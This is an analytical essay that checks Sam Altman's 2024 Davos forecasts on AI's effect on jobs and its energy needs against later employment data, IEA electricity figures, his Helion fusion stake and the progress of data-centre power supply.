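In the conversation with Comyn on 26 May 2026, Altman said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as "delighted to be wrong". He said he had raised the danger because it seemed real, and that "it still may" be. He gave no figures.

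To explain, he returned to the argument about chess. He had let an AI answer his emails and Slack messages, with a note saying it was Sam's AI, but went back to writing some replies himself because he found that people care about dealing with people. This made him think many jobs have a human part that AI can't replace.

The remark seems inconsistent with his Davos forecast that jobs would change much less than people thought. If he already expected AI to wipe out many junior office jobs within a couple of years, either the forecast was milder than his real opinion or he thought other people expected worse. He may instead have become more pessimistic after Davos and later moved back towards his forecast. Moneywise's *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI* recalls that about a year before the Sydney event he said on his brother's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", and The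 Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that he had described customer service jobs as "totally, totally gone" in the near future. Either way, the Davos forecast had been more accurate than his later fears.

Smith offers a less flattering explanation for AI executives' softer tone. Polls showed Americans turning strongly against AI, politicians had begun to talk about nationalizing the big AI companies, and promising to make people obsolete was, in Smith's words, "a bad sales pitch". He also suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to look friendlier than Anthropic, whose leaders talk more about job losses. The same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) quoted the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah on the "real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale. Moneywise adds that OpenAI was preparing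 to sell shares to the public.

Smith doesn't think the change was only public relations, though, and calls it "more evolution than revolution". In 2014 Altman warned of "a new idle class", and in 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. But in 2024 he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and said much the same in 2025. The employment figures also gave him an honest reason to change his mind. The Next Web notes that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effects on American workers, found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations through March 2026.

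By October, despite his earlier reassurance, Altman was again saying that AI would upend jobs, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026). But he thought young people who started businesses could benefit.

### Jobs before AGI and after it

Altman's forecast was about AGI, and the job figures mostly reflect the effects of weaker systems. Total employment could stay steady until AGI arrived and then fall sharply, in which case we would have learned very little from the figures so far. They do offer some support for slow diffusion, because total employment hardly responded to large gains in AI's abilities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI's scores on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024, and a 2025 finding that AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable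 tasks.

How far that pattern will continue depends partly on whether AGI has arrived yet, and people will disagree about that if they define AGI differently. Altman was calling Astra "very AGI-like" before its release, but even if it counts as AGI, these figures can't show its effects. The American payroll records end in June 2026 and the Canadian surveys end in August, before employers could use it.

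## The energy forecast and what has happened since

Altman's energy forecast, also from the Bloomberg conversation, is easier to check than his jobs forecast. According to Bloomberg Law, he thought it "totally fair" to say that AI would need "a lot more energy". Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024) quoted his best-known line about this, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough."

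*OpenAI's Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot* (Sloan, 2024) gives a longer version of the quotation. Altman's two examples of a breakthrough are nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms together, as happens in the sun, and "radically cheaper" solar power with storage. He also wished the world would embrace fission, the kind of nuclear power already in use. He said AI's demand for energy would force more investment in energy technologies, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon".

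Altman claimed that AI would use far more power than people expected, that it could not "get there" without a breakthrough, and that the new supply would not come from fossil fuels.

### Altman's stake in fusion

Altman stood to gain if people believed the second claim. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion Energy, a fusion company near Seattle whose board he had chaired since 2015. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and GeekWire reported that he owned about a third of Helion, worth some $1.65 billion in late 2025. At that time, investors valued the whole company at $5.4 billion. In June 2026 they valued it at $15.5 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). If Altman kept all his shares, they were then worth roughly $4.6 billion.

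He also testified that in late 2022, about a year before Davos, he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt with OpenAI*, 2026). The two companies signed an agreement on future power in 2024, and Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides". A congressional committee has since asked him how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest, and ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to look into the matter.

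Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 but kept his stake. OpenAI was then in talks to buy an eighth of Helion's output, according to an Axios report cited in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026). His stake is a good reason to check his claims about energy against other people's figures, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, since he first invested in Helion seven years before ChatGPT came out.

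### Did AI use more power than people expected?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, published a forecast called *Electricity 2024* that same month. S&P Global (2024) reported on it eight days after Altman spoke, so the forecast is a good record of what specialists expected at the time. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the part about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The IEA estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies used 460 terawatt-hours (460 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2022. It expected them to use just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050.

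Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 110 of the 460 terawatt-hours and 160 of the 800. Without them, the IEA expected data centres' use to grow from 350 terawatt-hours to about 640, or about 16% a year. At that rate, they would have used about 550 in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, puts the actual figure at 485, about 12% less. Use rose by 17% in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would bring it to about 570, still short of the forecast 640.

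Data centres have therefore used less electricity than the IEA expected when Altman said people were underestimating the need. But he was talking about AI, which accounts for only part of that use. The IEA had expected AI to use at least ten times as much electricity in 2026 as in 2023. It estimated that the servers shipped in 2023 by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, used 7.3 terawatt-hours a year, so ten times as much in 2026 would be 73 terawatt-hours.

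The IEA's April report gives no total for AI's electricity use in 2025, but the agency's projections allow a rough estimate. It expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. In November 2026 it projected that all data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, or about 390 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. If use at AI-focused sites triples by growing that much, they used a little under 200 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 40% of the total for all data centres.

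That is well above 73, though the higher number covers whole buildings, including their cooling, and the lower one covers only a single company's servers. Still, Altman's first claim looks much stronger for AI alone than for data centres as a whole.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, or roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. The 1,000 terawatt-hours projected for 2030 would average about 114 gigawatts. That increase would require growth of nearly 16% a year, about the rate the IEA had forecast in January 2024. Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the world total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and the agency expects their share to be around 3% in 2030.

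### AI without fusion

AI has improved enormously since January 2024 without commercial fusion power. When Altman testified in May 2026, OpenAI had received no electricity from Helion.

Helion's first power plant, Orion, is under construction in Washington state. Most fusion designs would use the reaction's heat to make steam, but Helion plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy power from the plant starting in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that on its website, Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year. "We will not, in no universe, have 50 megawatts hit full operation in 2028," said Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director. Helion now aims for full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What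 the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants from the Next Congress* (2026).

Helion has also lowered the goal for its prototype, Polaris, which it once said would generate more electricity than it used as soon as 2024. It now aims only to show that some fusion energy can be turned into electricity. Neuhauser describes two academic papers from 2026 that question the design. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas thinks a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. The German physicist Karl Lackner doubts that the fuel's ions would stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion assumes. Helion answers that it can recover electricity more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the ions cool. The US government is hopeful enough to plan a $175 million investment in the company, Stenlund (2026) reported in *USA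 går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*.

Even if Orion works, it will be small next to OpenAI's plans. Axios reported talks about 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Orion is due to reach its full power of 50 megawatts in 2030, when it would take a hundred plants of that size to supply 5 gigawatts.

### What powers the data centres

Altman has given up the third claim, at least for the near term. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him in October 2025 what would most likely ease the energy shortage soon, he answered, "Short-term, natural gas" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). He still expected fusion and solar power to dominate in the long term. Fortune (2026) reported that four months later he said the world needed to move very quickly toward "nuclear, or wind, or solar."

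Most data centre developers prefer to connect to the public grid, which in most countries still gets some of its power from coal or gas. In the United States, where connections are slow, developers have also started planning gas generators on their own sites. The IEA thinks on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building by April 2026. Developers also need to install 30% to 70% more on-site gas capacity than the data centre uses, because generators break down and the computers' demand fluctuates.

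Big technology companies have also signed contracts for power from nuclear fission. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) lists Google's deal for small reactors, an Amazon deal, and Microsoft's plan to use power from Three Mile Island, the site of a 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania. Altman deserves some credit here because he said at Davos that he wanted more fission, but it was not the breakthrough he said AI needed.

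Data centres are adding batteries to smooth out swings in their power demand rather than to store cheap solar power. The load at an AI data centre can change by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. The startup Exowatt, in which Altman has invested, hoped in 2024 to cut the price of solar power to one cent per kilowatt-hour, when American industry was paying about eight. The head of one data centre company told Sloan he didn't expect technologies like Exowatt's to have any real effect for three to five years.

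OpenAI has limited control over how its computers get their power. Altman told Cowen that OpenAI doesn't run its own data centres and relies on Microsoft, Oracle or other companies to run them.

He also told Cowen that energy was OpenAI's biggest constraint. When Cowen asked why the industry didn't just make more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, he replied, "Because we need to make more electrons." The IEA's longer list of obstacles includes slow grid connections, a shortage of gas turbines, and local opposition. The agency expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. The projects have also become too expensive for technology companies to fund on their own, so building them depends on investors staying enthusiastic.

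Almost everything on that list is something companies already know how to make or governments know how to approve. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* points out that a data centre can be running in two or three years, while power plants and grids usually take longer. Cheap fusion would help builders, but for now they are mostly waiting for turbines, cables and permits.

### What "there" may have meant

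Altman may have meant AI on a much larger scale than today's. Reuters took him to be talking about future AI. The 50 gigawatts that OpenAI has discussed with Helion is nearly as much as all the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 16% a year after 2030, it would reach about 4,250 terawatt-hours in 2040, or 15% of all the electricity the world used in 2025. Adding that much without fossil fuels would be hard unless some clean source became much cheaper.

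The IEA doesn't expect such a steep rise. Even in the highest scenario it published in 2025, data centres use a little over 1,700 terawatt-hours in 2035, or 4.4% of the world's electricity. This defence is also almost impossible to test, because the quoted remarks give no date or amount. Altman can always say he meant something further off, however far AI gets without a breakthrough.

AI is also getting cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Cost isn't the same as energy, but the IEA says the energy used per AI task has also fallen at least tenfold a year recently. In January 2024 the agency calculated that answering every Google search with ChatGPT would take almost 10 terawatt-hours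 of extra electricity a year. By April 2026 it thought simple AI queries could replace all conventional internet searches using less than 4 terawatt-hours a year.

Total energy use has still risen. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If each task took a tenth of the energy, they could have done 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. In practice, many of the tasks are different, such as making videos or having an AI agent work through a long job, and these can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Demand has so far grown faster than efficiency, and Altman expects that to continue. He told Cowen that "people will always want more compute if it's cheaper".

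### Can AI need so much power and change so little?

Popular Science reported the two Davos forecasts together and noted that an AI revolution that needed so much energy might turn out less shocking than Altman had once claimed. It does sound odd that AI would need a new source of energy yet leave the world much the same.

But electricity use is a poor guide to how much a technology changes people's lives. Cryptocurrencies used about as much electricity as the Netherlands in 2022, and most people could ignore them. Replacing every internet search with an AI answer might change how billions of people learn things, and it would take less than 1% of the electricity data centres use now. The 485 terawatt-hours data centres used in 2025 show plenty of demand for computing, but not whether people are using it for medical research or entertainment.

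Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. They may be overbuilding, in which case the spending is weak evidence of AI's eventual effects. If they aren't, customers will have to cover the cost, and businesses will pay that much only if AI does a great deal of valuable work. Altman's energy forecast fits the "10,000 great virtual employees" he described in the same conversation much better than it fits his forecast that jobs would hardly change.
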